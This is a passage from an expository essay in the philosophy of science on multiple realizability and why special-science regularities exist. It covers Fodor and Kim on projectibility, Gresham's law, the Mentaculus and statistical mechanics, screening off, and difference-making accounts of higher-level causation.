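Fodor also needed to explain how pain can be projectible when the list is not. He had said in his 1974 paper that replacing a description in a law with another that applies to the same things does not always produce a law. Evidence seems to work similarly. A nurse who has seen many patients in pain may reasonably expect the next one to be distracted, but have no opinion about the next patient with "Nh or Nr or Nm", having never heard of those states. Block replies that this shows only what the nurse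 is justified in believing. Kim needs a more objective notion, the support that evidence gives to a prediction whether or not anyone knows it. That kind of support should carry over between two descriptions that must always apply together.

If projectibility does carry over between pain and the list of its physical realizations, though, the inference can run in either direction. Kim infers that pain is unprojectible because the list is, but one could equally infer that the list is projectible, however untidy it looks, because pain is. Kim saw this possibility but preferred his own direction because psychological regularities hold only thanks to physical ones. That is a good reason to want a physical explanation of why different pains have similar effects, but it does not show that no such explanation exists.

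Fodor made a related point with an old advertising question about what makes the cereal Wheaties the breakfast of champions. One answer is that lots of champions eat it. A nutritionist might instead cite its vitamins. For Kim, the question of what makes all pains pains has only the first sort of answer, which is that they all fit our concept of pain. Block compares this with dormitivity, the property of causing sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both have it, but they differ in their chemistry and in how they work. If tests showed that secobarbital causes cancer, we would have little reason to expect the same of diazepam. A science of pain based only on the fact that pains play the role of pain would be no more useful than a science of dormitivity.

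This exchange shows that vocabulary irreducible to physics is easy to find. "Dormitive", "table" and "within three miles of the Eiffel Tower" match no natural kind in physics, but they have no science of their own. If there are laws about money, multiple realizability shows that physicists cannot restate them in terms of physical kinds, but it does not show that there are such laws. Where a regularity does hold across very different realizers, something must explain why the differences do not matter. As Loewer (2009) recounts in *Why is there anything except physics?*, Fodor himself took this problem seriously and, in answering Kim, asked why there is anything except physics.

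### What natural selection can explain

Lawrence Shapiro sharpened the problem in 2000 into a dilemma, which Rosenberg (2001) sets out in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*. If the realizers of a higher-level kind share the feature that produces its effects, then the kind reduces to that feature, and the special science has no laws of its own. If they share no such feature, there is no reason to expect them to obey a common law, and the special science has no laws at all. In Shapiro's example, eyes that form images with a lens may differ in many ways, but the lens is what matters for the image.

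Natural selection offers a possible solution. Selection favours variants for their effects on survival and reproduction, so it does not favour one structure over another when both have the same effects. Rosenberg infers that very different structures will come to perform the same function, especially as organisms grow more complex. Competition adds to the variety because each new adaptation in one lineage changes what works for its competitors. He illustrates this with the claim that all genes are made of DNA, which proved false when biologists found that some viruses use RNA. They then found prions, proteins that pass on their shape to other proteins, so some molecules with a hereditary function are not nucleic acids.

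This explains well why functions have many realizers, but it explains less about why those realizers should obey common laws. Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, considers David Papineau's proposal that selection has given many species some mechanism that responds to injury and leads the animal to avoid its source. If so, we can expect those two connections in any species with such a mechanism, whatever it is made of. But we can't expect the mechanisms to share anything else, because selection required only that they do this job. Godman cites a similar complaint by Mark Couch that vision scientists learn little from being told that all eyes respond to light, and that few other generalizations hold of every type of eye.

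The kinds that scientists value support many predictions, including ones nobody had in mind when defining the kind. Godman takes this idea from John Stuart Mill, who contrasted horses with white horses. Someone who has dissected a few horses can predict much of the next one's anatomy. Beyond what all horses share, white horses have in common only their colour and whatever causes it or results from it.

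Rosenberg concludes that generalizations about functions are at best temporary, because evolution will keep producing new mechanisms. Defenders of the special sciences therefore need an account of how a science can explain things without laws. Rosenberg quotes one candidate from Philip Kitcher, who explains why genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently. Chromosomes come in pairs, the members of a pair swap matching segments, and one member of each pair then goes into the egg or sperm. If each member of a pair has a one-half chance of being chosen, and the choices are independent, then any particular combination from two pairs has a chance of one quarter, whether the pairs are chromosomes or playing cards.

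Kitcher's explanation shows why the chemistry of chromosomes is irrelevant to the result, because anything that goes through this process will have independent chances. The explanation resembles Abbott's cases in which a regularity follows from the definitions of the things involved. Biologists still have to find out whether real cells carry out the process, and some genes interfere with it. In mice, a variant called the t haplotype reaches most of a male carrier's offspring instead of half.

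### Limits on how to build a thinker

Block adds that, apart from selection, the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. He calls this the "Disney principle" because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real teacup does not have enough structure to do either. He guesses, for example, that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think. These limits make realizers resemble one another. Anything that works as an eye must bring light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough for that.

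Selection, learning and deliberate design then lead different lineages to the few available options. Because the limits apply to everything that can evolve, they can produce similarities that selection never favoured for their own sake. This matters because, as Block admits, it is easy to invent stories about what selection favours. For example, one could say that pain usefully distracts us by making us attend to the injury, but a person with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better to ignore the ankle.

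His best example of a law across realizers comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, and the probability falls exponentially with distance, meaning how different the stimuli seem to the animal. If a pigeon is half as likely to peck at a colour one unit away, it will be a quarter as likely at two units and an eighth as likely at three. Shepard found curves of this shape in pigeons responding to colours and in people responding to Morse code. He also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. We can therefore expect the curve in species we haven't tested, even if their brains are very different.

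Other regularities depend on the details of a particular realization. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek. The brain area that receives signals from the hand lies next to the area for the face, and signals from the face spread into it once the hand's signals stop. We have no reason to expect this in a creature whose brain is laid out differently. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt toothache where dentists had once worked on them without anaesthetic, and this too is probably a by-product of how the human nervous system is wired.

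Evidence from one species can therefore support predictions about stimulus generalization in another, but it is almost no evidence about phantom hands. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and relative to the properties we want to predict. Even jade qualifies to a small degree. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, and because only a limited number of structures can give a stone that appearance, a million green samples of one are slight evidence about the other.

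Much of the antireductionist consensus survives on this view. Block agrees with Fodor and Putnam that there are laws of perception in evolved creatures whose brains differ a good deal physically. He sees no reason to believe in a science of all possible perceivers, and thinks Kim is probably right about that. If reduction requires an absolute distinction between kinds and non-kinds, whether perception reduces to physics has no definite answer. Block also distinguishes projectibility from causation. Designers make sure that pens in general don't dissolve in ink, so we can safely predict that the next pen won't, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything.

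Shapiro could object that the Disney principle leads back to reduction, since it identifies a feature that the realizers share. Whether it does depends on how physical that feature is. Human lenses consist mostly of water and protein, while the lenses of trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures, were made of the mineral calcite. Both focus light because they are transparent and bend it. That explanation belongs to optics, so in one sense it is a reduction. But transparency itself has many realizers, so the explanation does not identify a single chemical kind common to all lenses.

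### Copying and shared history

Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, thinks most of this discussion looks for the source of similarity in the wrong place. Samples of a chemical compound behave alike because of their structure, wherever and whenever they occur. Cats, by contrast, are alike because they descend from other cats and have lived in much the same surroundings. She calls such groups historical kinds, whose members resemble one another because of copying or because one continuing environment has shaped them all.

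A car model is a clear case. Every 1969 Plymouth Valiant came from the same plan and from much the same materials, machines and workers. A mechanic who has seen a few can predict that the next one's fenders will rust before its body does and that its ball joints will soon need replacing. These generalizations have exceptions because copying is imperfect and circumstances vary, just as the generalization that cats have tails has an exception in Manx cats. Fodor attributed such exceptions to the variety of physical realizers, but on this account they would occur even if all the realizers worked the same way.

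Historical kinds support inductions without a strict law, but only as far as the shared history extends. Millikan therefore agrees with Kim that there can't be one science of human and Martian minds. If we define psychological states by their causes and effects, humans and Martians who have the same states will obey the same principles by definition, but we would learn nothing further about Martians by studying humans. She also doubts that selection can support such inductions, because a shared way of life does not guarantee a shared solution. Fish, penguins and otters swim with similar motions, but frogs also swim underwater and move quite differently.

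Within one species, however, learning produces the combination that Fodor wanted. People are born with broadly similar desires and find different ways to satisfy them. One person gets help by charm and another by threats, and people use different methods to multiply in their heads. Millikan expects rough laws about what humans will manage to do, even though the mechanisms vary from person to person.

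Godman extends the idea to culture. The followers of a religion such as Buddhism share many beliefs and practices because they learned them from one another, so an anthropologist who has studied some followers can predict much about others. This social learning makes the kind projectible. We should also expect the kind to have many physical realizers, because social learning passes on the content of a belief without copying the brain state that realizes it in the teacher.

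Gresham's law seems to hold for currencies with quite separate origins, so copying alone would not explain it. A better explanation starts from the rule that two kinds of money count equally. Suppose two coins each count as 25 cents, but one is worth 36 cents elsewhere. Anyone who knows this and prefers more wealth to less will pay a 25-cent bill with the other coin. This reasoning does not depend on what money is made of. Evidence about coins therefore supports a prediction about paper, as long as the people are similar and the rule is in force, whereas evidence from a million pieces of jadeite does not support a prediction about nephrite. During the American Civil War the government issued paper dollars as legal tender, and gold coins disappeared from everyday trade in the eastern states. In California, most merchants refused to take the paper at face value, and gold stayed in circulation.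 Fodor expected a lower-level science to explain such exceptions, but economists can explain this one using economics alone.

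## Why are there stable higher-level regularities at all?

Economists can explain Gresham's law by how people treat two coins of equal face value. But people and coins consist of particles, and money does not appear in the laws of particle physics. Fodor, as Loewer quotes him, did not "even know how to think about why" there is anything except physics, and he suggested that this question was almost as hard as why there is anything at all.

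Fodor, who accepted that coins and purses exist, was puzzled that so many different motions of particles lead to the same large-scale result. In the 1920s, for example, the German government issued huge quantities of paper money, and people hoarded gold. The particles moved quite differently from one purse to the next and followed only the laws of physics, yet gold went out of circulation across the country. *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (Callender and Cohen 2010) discusses the worry that such higher-level laws would need a conspiracy among fundamental particles.

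Physical laws make the puzzle harder. Loewer (2011), in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics*, considers an ice cube in a bucket of warm water. A vast number of exact particle arrangements fit that description. Under the laws of motion, most of them evolve into a bucket without ice, but some evolve into a larger ice cube in warmer water, and a few into a cloud that looks like the Queen. So we can predict almost nothing about ice cubes from the laws of motion alone. These laws also work equally well backwards in time, whereas Gresham's law has a direction, since bad money leads people to hoard good money and not the reverse.

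A related question is why we should pursue sciences other than physics. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, answer that a science is justified if it provides causal explanations, whether or not the things it studies are multiply realizable. But a science can provide such explanations only if there are patterns for it to find, as Harjit Bhogal notes in *Levels of Explanation* (2024), edited by Katie Robertson and Alastair Wilson. He takes Fodor to have been asking why those patterns exist.

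### Extra laws, or a useful description?

Loewer distinguishes two readings of nonreductive physicalism. On the metaphysical reading, the laws of the special sciences are facts additional to all the physical facts and laws. On the light reading, physics generates all the lawful structure there is, and the special sciences describe the parts that matter to us, in terms that are not part of physics. On either reading, a biologist can confirm Mendel's laws without knowing how particles implement them.

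Loewer thinks Fodor held the metaphysical view. Fodor wrote that there are special sciences because of "the way the world is put together", not because of the limits of our knowledge. Loewer also recalls a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God hands the angels a list of psychological laws. The angels ask which physics He prefers, and God replies that He doesn't care, as long as it implements those laws.

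Against this view, Loewer imagines two worlds with the same particles moving in the same way under the same physical laws. In one, Gresham's law is an extra law of nature, and in the other it is not. Since the physical facts fix the economic ones, both worlds contain the same coins, purchases and hoards. The generalization that bad money drives out good is equally true in both, and would remain so in any other circumstances that physics allows. The extra law therefore does not make people hoard gold.

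Fodor thought that we need such laws for other purposes too, such as supporting counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, if the German government had not issued the paper money, people would not have hoarded gold. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, this is true if people do not hoard gold in the possible worlds most like ours in which the government issues no paper money. According to Loewer, which worlds are most like ours depends only on physical facts and laws. His two imagined worlds share these, so the counterfactual is either true in both or false in both.

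He allows one exception. Gresham's law might still hold if physics were Newtonian, and that counterfactual might be true only in the world with the extra law, but nobody can change the laws of physics to find out.

It is also hard to see what the extra law would add to explanation, since economists in the world without it can still cite the regularity, which still supports counterfactuals. As for confirmation, Loewer imagines two scientists who draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, except that one of them also believes in irreducible economic laws. They make the same predictions and are equally successful, so it would be strange to call only one of them justified.

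To resist the argument about counterfactuals, Fodor would have to say that a counterfactual can become false when we replace "the government issued paper money" with a complete list of the physical ways of issuing it. Such a replacement might affect what a person has reason to believe, but it can hardly affect what would have happened. Like Morris's argument from simplicity about pain, Loewer's argument does not prove that the extra laws do not exist, but it removes the reasons for believing in them. The light reading survives, but its defenders still have to explain why physics produces any economic structure at all.

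### Eighty-two male years

In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot reported that London had christened more boys than girls in each of 82 years. If each year were equally likely to have a majority of boys or of girls, the chance of this would be 2⁻⁸², or about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. Arbuthnot attributed the pattern to divine providence.

Kitcher uses this record to argue that physics can leave something unexplained. In a passage that Loewer quotes, he imagines a complete physical account of each conception and the pregnancy that followed, one after another, through all 82 years. Adding up the births would show that more boys than girls were born in every year, but Kitcher says it would not show the pattern to be "anything more than a gigantic coincidence".

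He prefers the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation, which is based on natural selection. Every child has one father and one mother. If 100 men and 120 women have 240 children between them, the average man has 2.4 children and the average woman has 2. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will then have more grandchildren than other parents, so the tendency will spread until men are no longer scarce. If women become scarce, selection favours daughters in the same way. The numbers of men and women at breeding age should therefore end up roughly equal.

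Weslake, in *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, adds that more boys than girls died young, so equal numbers of adult men and women required more boys to be born. If 15 per cent of boys and 10 per cent of girls die before adulthood, equal numbers of adults require about 106 boys to be born for every 100 girls. In a city with 10,000 births a year, the chance that more girls than boys will be born in a given year is then only about 1 in 500. The chance that more boys than girls will be born in each of 82 consecutive years is about 84 per cent.

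Loewer agrees that Kitcher has noticed something important, but he denies that extra laws would help. If the male years follow from physics, a further law cannot make them less of a coincidence. If they do not, physics is incomplete or mistaken, which Fodor did not believe. Loewer thinks the birth-by-birth account lacks the probabilities of the events it describes. He says an ideal calculator could work out how likely the male years were, given the right probabilities for the arrangements of particles compatible with London's condition at the start.

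This answers the charge of coincidence, but it doesn't make Fisher's explanation redundant. Weslake finds Kitcher's talk of coincidence hard to make sense of and attributes the advantage of Fisher's explanation to its generality. Fisher's reasoning applies to any population that meets its conditions, whatever the members are made of, whereas the physical derivation applies only to one history of London. Someone who had only the derivation would not know that the same thing should happen in Paris.

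### Why almost every arrangement behaves alike

Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the behaviour of large systems to the motions of their particles, shows how probabilities can produce a law without any coordination among the particles. A system's microstate is the exact position and velocity of every particle in it, and its macrostate is its temperature, pressure and other large-scale properties.

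Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, and each is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the molecules took up a new random arrangement a billion times a second, this would happen about once every 40 trillion years on average. But about 96 per cent of the time, the left half would contain between 40 and 60 molecules. So if a partition confines the gas to the left half and is then removed, the gas will almost certainly spread out. This happens because nearly all the ways the molecules could move lead to it, and it requires no coordination among them.

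The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann applied this reasoning to heat. Only a tiny share of the microstates that fit an ice cube in warm water would lead to the ice growing. If we treat that share as a probability, the ice will almost certainly melt. The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, then becomes a statement about what is overwhelmingly likely.

However, the same reasoning gives absurd results about the past. Since the laws of motion work the same way forwards and backwards in time, most of the microstates that fit a half-melted ice cube came from a state with less ice. If we find an ice cube in a martini glass that has stood undisturbed in a warm room for an hour, Boltzmann's probabilities imply that it probably formed by itself out of warm liquid.

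Loewer adopts a solution from the philosopher David Albert, who adds two laws to the laws of motion. The first is that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. Its matter was hot and evenly spread, which counts as low entropy because gravity tends to pull matter into clumps. The second is a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning. Histories in which ice cubes form out of warm liquid are then extremely unlikely, because they do not fit a universe whose entropy has been rising since the start. Albert and Loewer call these laws and the laws of motion together the Mentaculus, after a "probability map of the universe" in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

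The package assigns a probability to everything that could physically happen, not only to the behaviour of heat. Loewer therefore conjectures that all the regularities of the special sciences follow from it. To derive Gresham's law, we would start with a description of the Earth at some time, including its societies, courts and currencies, and add that good and bad money circulate together. The package should then assign a high probability to people hoarding the good money.

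### How far has anyone carried this?

Nobody has done that calculation for the case of money. The Mentaculus has succeeded in thermodynamics, but Loewer has only outlined arguments for extending it to records and causes. He argues, for example, that snow on the ground is a record of last night's weather only if the ground was bare before that. Reading any record requires assuming an earlier condition, and he traces this chain of assumptions back to the beginning of the universe.

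Weslake thinks the Mentaculus's success in thermodynamics gives us little reason to trust it about other things. He considers a weaker theory that assigns the same probabilities to thermodynamic events but leaves the other probabilities open. This weaker theory has passed every test that the Mentaculus has passed. Albert had claimed that the Mentaculus even makes it likely that people put spatulas in kitchens and not in bathrooms. Weslake replies that a low-entropy beginning is just as compatible with aliens who secretly move spatulas into bathrooms. Our excellent evidence against such aliens doesn't come from statistical mechanics.

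Another problem is that many biological laws depend on accidents early in evolution, so if the universe started again from another typical microstate, different laws would probably hold. Loewer responds by calculating the probabilities from the state of the world after those accidents. But this also makes some generalizations that are not laws probable. Given the present state of the universe, it is very likely that no sphere of gold is a mile wide, a standard philosophical example of a truth that is not a law. Michael Hicks, in Robertson and Wilson's collection, adds that the laws of population genetics depend on the structure of molecules, which a description of the large-scale state leaves out.

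Frisch (2010), in *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann*, finds a tension within Albert and Loewer's view. They hold that the laws of nature are the statements that best combine simplicity with information about the world, and they judge information partly by its usefulness to us. Frisch argues that, by this standard, the laws of the special sciences should be among the laws of nature and not merely follow from them.

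These objections count against the claim that the Mentaculus contains every law. They are weaker objections to its answer to Fodor, who could not see how disorderly small-scale behaviour could produce stable large-scale behaviour. The gas in the box shows how it can. For economies and ecosystems, we need a reason to think that their small-scale details average out in a similar way.

### Foxes, rabbits and cancelled details

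Michael Strevens offers such a reason for ecosystems in his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection. He starts with a standard model in which x is the number of rabbits and y is the number of foxes:

- rate of change of x = Rx − Pxy
- rate of change of y = Qxy − Sy

R is the rate at which rabbits reproduce, S is the rate at which foxes die, and P and Q reflect how often foxes catch rabbits and how much this helps the foxes breed. With R = 0.5, P = 0.005, Q = 0.0001 and S = 0.2 per year, the populations balance at 2,000 rabbits and 100 foxes. If a poison kills an extra tenth of each species per year, R falls to 0.4 and S rises to 0.3, so the populations balance at 3,000 rabbits and 80 foxes. Surprisingly, a poison that harms both species leaves more rabbits. Strevens says that models this simple seldom predict actual population sizes well, but they do predict this general kind of effect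 correctly.

The model leaves out where each animal is, even though a rabbit's position relative to a fox can decide whether the rabbit lives. Strevens argues that such details cancel out, as one rabbit wanders into a fox's path while another wanders out of it. If each of 10,000 rabbits has a 30 per cent chance of dying this year, independently of the others, the number of deaths will be between 2,900 and 3,100 about 97 per cent of the time.

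Strevens points out that events can affect one another and still be statistically independent. If two tossed coins collide in the air, the collision may change how both land, yet under a wide range of conditions the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the other. He argues that something similar holds for animals in the same field, even though they compete, collide and eat one another. Small, chaotic variations in how they move give each animal of a given age and state of health much the same risk. Chaos alone is not enough to produce stable regularities, though, since changing a single cell in the Game of Life can change the whole outcome.

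Strevens expects details to cancel out when a large-scale change is the sum of many small, roughly independent events whose probabilities depend only on large-scale conditions. Gases and many animal populations meet these conditions. Parts of an economy may too, but a bank run does not, because each withdrawal makes the next more likely.

### When different materials behave the same way

Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, has studied cases in which the details are irrelevant for another reason. Materials with very different components can share the same large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. For instance, a magnet loses its magnetism as it warms toward a critical temperature, and a liquid and its vapour become closer in density as they warm toward their own critical temperature. In many magnets, the magnetism is proportional to roughly the 0.33 power of the remaining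 temperature gap, and so is the difference in density between liquid and vapour. Both quantities roughly halve when the gap becomes eight times smaller.

Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly redescribing a system on a larger scale. In a simple example, each magnet in a row points up or down and directly affects only its neighbours. The correlation between neighbours is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. If we ignore every second magnet, the correlation between the remaining neighbours is the square of the original one. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03 over five rounds, while a correlation of 0.5 falls below 0.01 in three. On a large scale, both rows look like collections of independent magnets, despite their different starting correlations. For three-dimensional materials at their critical temperatures,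 the procedure leads to a more complicated shared description, which yields the common power.

This is a better explanation than a list of individual motions because it identifies which features matter and shows that the rest do not. But it works for few regularities. As Bhogal notes, Batterman himself accepts that it probably cannot explain what is common to logic gates made of silicon, water pipes, or cats, mice and cheese. Bhogal also doubts that it will ever explain regularities about foxes and rabbits. He adds that even if scientists explained every special-science regularity separately, they would be like someone who had explained each of Arbuthnot's births. They would not have shown why there are regularities in general.

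Bhogal's own answer begins with the point that we can define new properties without limit, so some are bound to form regular patterns in almost any world. He suggests that a property is suitable for a science because it belongs to a cluster of properties that explain one another, as preferences, prices and demand do. We should then expect the properties scientists study to obey regularities. Choosing such properties explains part of scientists' success, but Strevens gives evidence that it doesn't explain all of it. Ecologists apply their models to almost any population they want to understand, from foxes to malaria parasites, and when a model fails, they usually succeed by adding more large-scale information, such as the ages of the animals.

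### Screening off

Probability also gives a precise way to say that lower-level details have become irrelevant. Franklin and Robertson (2021), in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, use the example of a kettle. Let A be the fact that the water boils, B the fact that it is at 100°C, and L a full description of its molecules that guarantees B. Two conditions must hold:

- P(A | L) > P(A): learning about the molecules makes boiling more likely.
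- P(A | B and L) = P(A | B): once we know the temperature, learning about the molecules makes no further difference.

When both are true, the temperature screens off the molecular details. Suppose half the kettles in a kitchen are boiling. A full description of the molecules in one kettle might raise the probability that it is boiling from 0.5 to 1. But a thermometer reading of 100°C would already have raised it to 1, and swapping the positions of two molecules would not lower it.

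Franklin and Robertson call something emergent if it takes part in novel relationships that screen off lower-level details in this way. Unlike strong emergence, this is compatible with reduction. Their main example is the virus. They think viruses are real because viruses figure in reliable generalizations. People who recover from measles, for example, are usually immune for life, and the exact positions of the atoms in the virus particles that infected them make almost no difference. A "trout-turkey", an object philosophers make up by combining parts of a trout and a turkey, does not qualify because it figures in no such generalizations. Biologists may be able to understand viruses entirely in terms of nucleotides, the units of genetic material, and other molecules. This would count against viruses on the traditional view that only irreducible things deserve a place in our account of the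 world, but not on Franklin and Robertson's view.

Screening off tests whether we can ignore the details but doesn't explain why we can. For the kettle, statistical mechanics explains it, and for the rabbits, the explanation is that many small accidents cancel out. Franklin and Robertson also assume that higher-level causes are genuine and that someone can answer Kim's exclusion argument. A defender of Kim could accept both of their equations and still say that only the molecules make the water boil.

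## Can a higher-level property be a cause by making the difference?

Between 1988 and 1990, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit looked for a way to accept that only molecules cause anything without giving up explanations that cite temperature. In one of their examples, someone heats water in a sealed glass flask nearly to boiling point, and a moment later the glass cracks. A particular group of fast molecules produced the crack by breaking a particular bond in the glass. But in water that hot, another group would almost certainly have broken a bond if this one had not.

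Jackson and Pettit said that the temperature "programs" for the crack. They compared it to a line of computer code, which does not push electrons around but ensures that the machine running it contains electrical events that do. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer would have done so too. Jackson and Pettit counted this as causal relevance because it provides causal information that a full account of the molecules leaves out. Such an account describes how the glass broke, but not that other molecular motions at the same temperature would also have broken it, which someone needs to know before heating another flask.

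Critics say this account is epiphenomenalism under another name, since it implies that the temperature itself doesn't break anything. Even neutral readers disagree about how to classify the view. In his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, Weslake cites Jackson and Pettit for the idea that mental properties might figure in explanations without really being causes. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, count Jackson and Pettit among those who think a higher-level property and its realizer both cause the effect.

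The critics are right that programming is not production, but the temperature differs from the rash that comes before a fever. Cooling the water would save the flask, whereas removing the rash with a cream would not prevent the fever. If making a difference in this way is enough for causation, the temperature is a cause. Several philosophers have built theories of causation on this idea.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

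Stephen Yablo's best-known example, from 1992, is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. An experimenter shows it a scarlet card, and it pecks. Being scarlet guarantees being red, so the card's exact shade was sufficient for the peck. By Kim's reasoning, the card's redness then contributed nothing to causing it. Yablo thought the redness was the better candidate for the cause. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the card was scarlet would wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a crimson one. He proposed that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning that they should include enough to account for the effect and no more.

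Programming doesn't capture proportionality, because it includes no condition about the property's absence. Any way of being scarlet would have made the pigeon peck, so being scarlet programs for the peck just as being red does. In Pettit's terms, a property makes a difference to an effect if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give the idea a precise form. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two counterfactuals are true:

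1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. "At least 150 milligrams" passes both conditions. The first condition rules out causes that are too vague. "More than 50 milligrams" fails it because 100 would not have worked. The second rules out causes that are too specific. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails it because 200 would also have worked.

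List and Menzies follow David Lewis in judging a counterfactual by the possible situations most like the actual one. Lewis held that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself, so condition 1 is automatically true whenever F and G both occur. "More than 50 milligrams" would then count as what cured the patient, because the patient took such a dose and would not have recovered on 50 or less. List and Menzies avoid this result by departing from Lewis and including slightly different situations, such as a dose of 100 milligrams, among the nearest ones.

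The table applies both conditions to Yablo's pigeon and to another that has learned to peck only at scarlet. In each case the card is scarlet and the pigeon pecks. (List and Menzies make the shade crimson, but nothing depends on this.)

| Counterfactual | Pigeon that pecks at any red | Pigeon that pecks only at scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| If the card were red, the pigeon would peck | True | False, since the card might be crimson |
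| If the card were not red, it would not peck | True | True |
| If the card were scarlet, it would peck | True | True |
| If the card were not scarlet, it would not peck | False, since the card might be crimson | True |
| What makes the difference | Being red | Being scarlet |

For the second pigeon, the specific shade excludes the more general property, redness, as Kim would expect. For the first pigeon, the exclusion runs downward, with redness excluding the shade.

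In other cases, neither property excludes the other. Suppose the laboratory stocks only scarlet and blue cards. If the card had not been scarlet, it would have been blue, and neither pigeon would have pecked. Being red and being scarlet then both meet the two conditions, so both are causes.

### Exclusion as a matter of fact

Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* separates two principles that these cases test. One is that if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. The first pigeon is a counterexample if causes are difference-makers. The other is that a property and a distinct property that supervenes on it never both cause the same effect. List and Menzies prove that this principle holds in some causal systems and fails in others, so nobody can settle it by thinking about the concept of causation alone.

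List and Menzies's proof also shows when a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one. Suppose a mental property M makes the difference to some behaviour, and a neural property N realizes M on this occasion. N fails to make the difference exactly when, in at least one of the nearest situations without N, M is still present with another realizer and the behaviour still occurs. List and Menzies then call the causal relation between M and the behaviour realization-insensitive. They think people usually have such relations in mind when they make causal claims, since people expect a cause to keep having its effect when circumstances vary a little.

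The philosopher James Woodward discusses an experiment in which Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology recorded from single neurons in a brain region where monkeys plan their reaches. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average. If one sequence had not occurred, another with the same average would probably have taken its place, and the monkey would have made the same reach. So the intention to reach makes the difference, rather than the exact sequence of firing.

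This is a good argument against the exact sequence, but it gives less support to the intention, because the average firing rate is a neural property too. If that rate varies exactly with the intention, it passes the same two conditions. A reductionist can therefore identify the intention with the average firing rate and accept everything List and Menzies prove. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, endorses their defence of higher-level causes even though he thinks reduction is widespread in science and that multiple realizability is no obstacle to it.

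Kim would not accept the pigeon as a counterexample, because he meant his principle to apply to causes that produce their effects. List and Menzies answer that he never explains production, but refers to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as a basic notion. They consider defining a producer as something that would bring about its effect across a wide range of circumstances. A man who takes contraceptive pills would not become pregnant in any such circumstances, but the pills make no difference, since he would not have become pregnant without them. The example refutes that definition, but not the idea that producers pass on energy or momentum. That idea is clear enough, though it has trouble accounting for causation by absences and by muscles.

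They also point out that scientists look for difference-makers. A randomised trial compares what happens with and without a treatment, and people who want to change an effect need to know what it depends on. This is a strong reason to care about difference-making, whether or not production is also a legitimate sense of "cause".

### Changing one thing at a time

Woodward's own theory, interventionism, models causation on experiments. In Robertson and Wilson's collection, Vera Hoffmann-Kolss illustrates it with a person who swallows every pill with a large glass of water. One kind of pill is a painkiller and another is inert. Since water often relieves headaches, the person tends to feel better after taking either kind. To find out whether the inert pill does anything, we have to give it on some occasions and not on others while keeping the water and the painkiller the same. We then find that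 the headache does not depend on the inert pill.

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while every variable not on a path from X to Y stays fixed. An intervention must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. Pushing a barometer's needle by hand intervenes on the reading but leaves the weather unchanged. Pumping air out of the valley would also lower the reading, but not by an intervention on the reading, because it would affect the weather by another route.

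Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that when we test whether a higher-level property is a cause, we must not hold its physical base fixed. They modelled a proper test for epiphenomenalism on the work of the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, who doubted that changes to a parent's body affect what its offspring inherit. He thought that the parent's germ cells were responsible for both the parent's tail and the offspring's tail. So he cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and none of the 901 young had a shortened tail. The experiment was informative because he could remove a mouse's tail without changing its germ cells.

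If physicalism is true, nobody can remove a pain while holding fixed the neural process that realizes it. Sober made this point in terms of probability in 1999, as Weslake notes. Let N be everything physical that guarantees the pain. To find out whether pain raises the probability of a wince with N held fixed, we would compare P(wince | pain and N) with P(wince | no pain and N). The second quantity is P(wince and no pain and N) divided by P(no pain and N), which is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, so the comparison can't show that pain has no effect.

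In an example from outside the philosophy of mind, Hoffmann-Kolss considers a plant that grows well if more than 70 millimetres of rain fall in a summer month. This June, 85 millimetres fell. It would be pointless to test whether changing the rainfall from "more than 70" to "70 or less" affects the plant while holding it at exactly 85 millimetres. Anyone who insisted on such tests would also have to deny that the 85 millimetres of rain were a cause, because that amount depends in turn on the exact volume of every raindrop.

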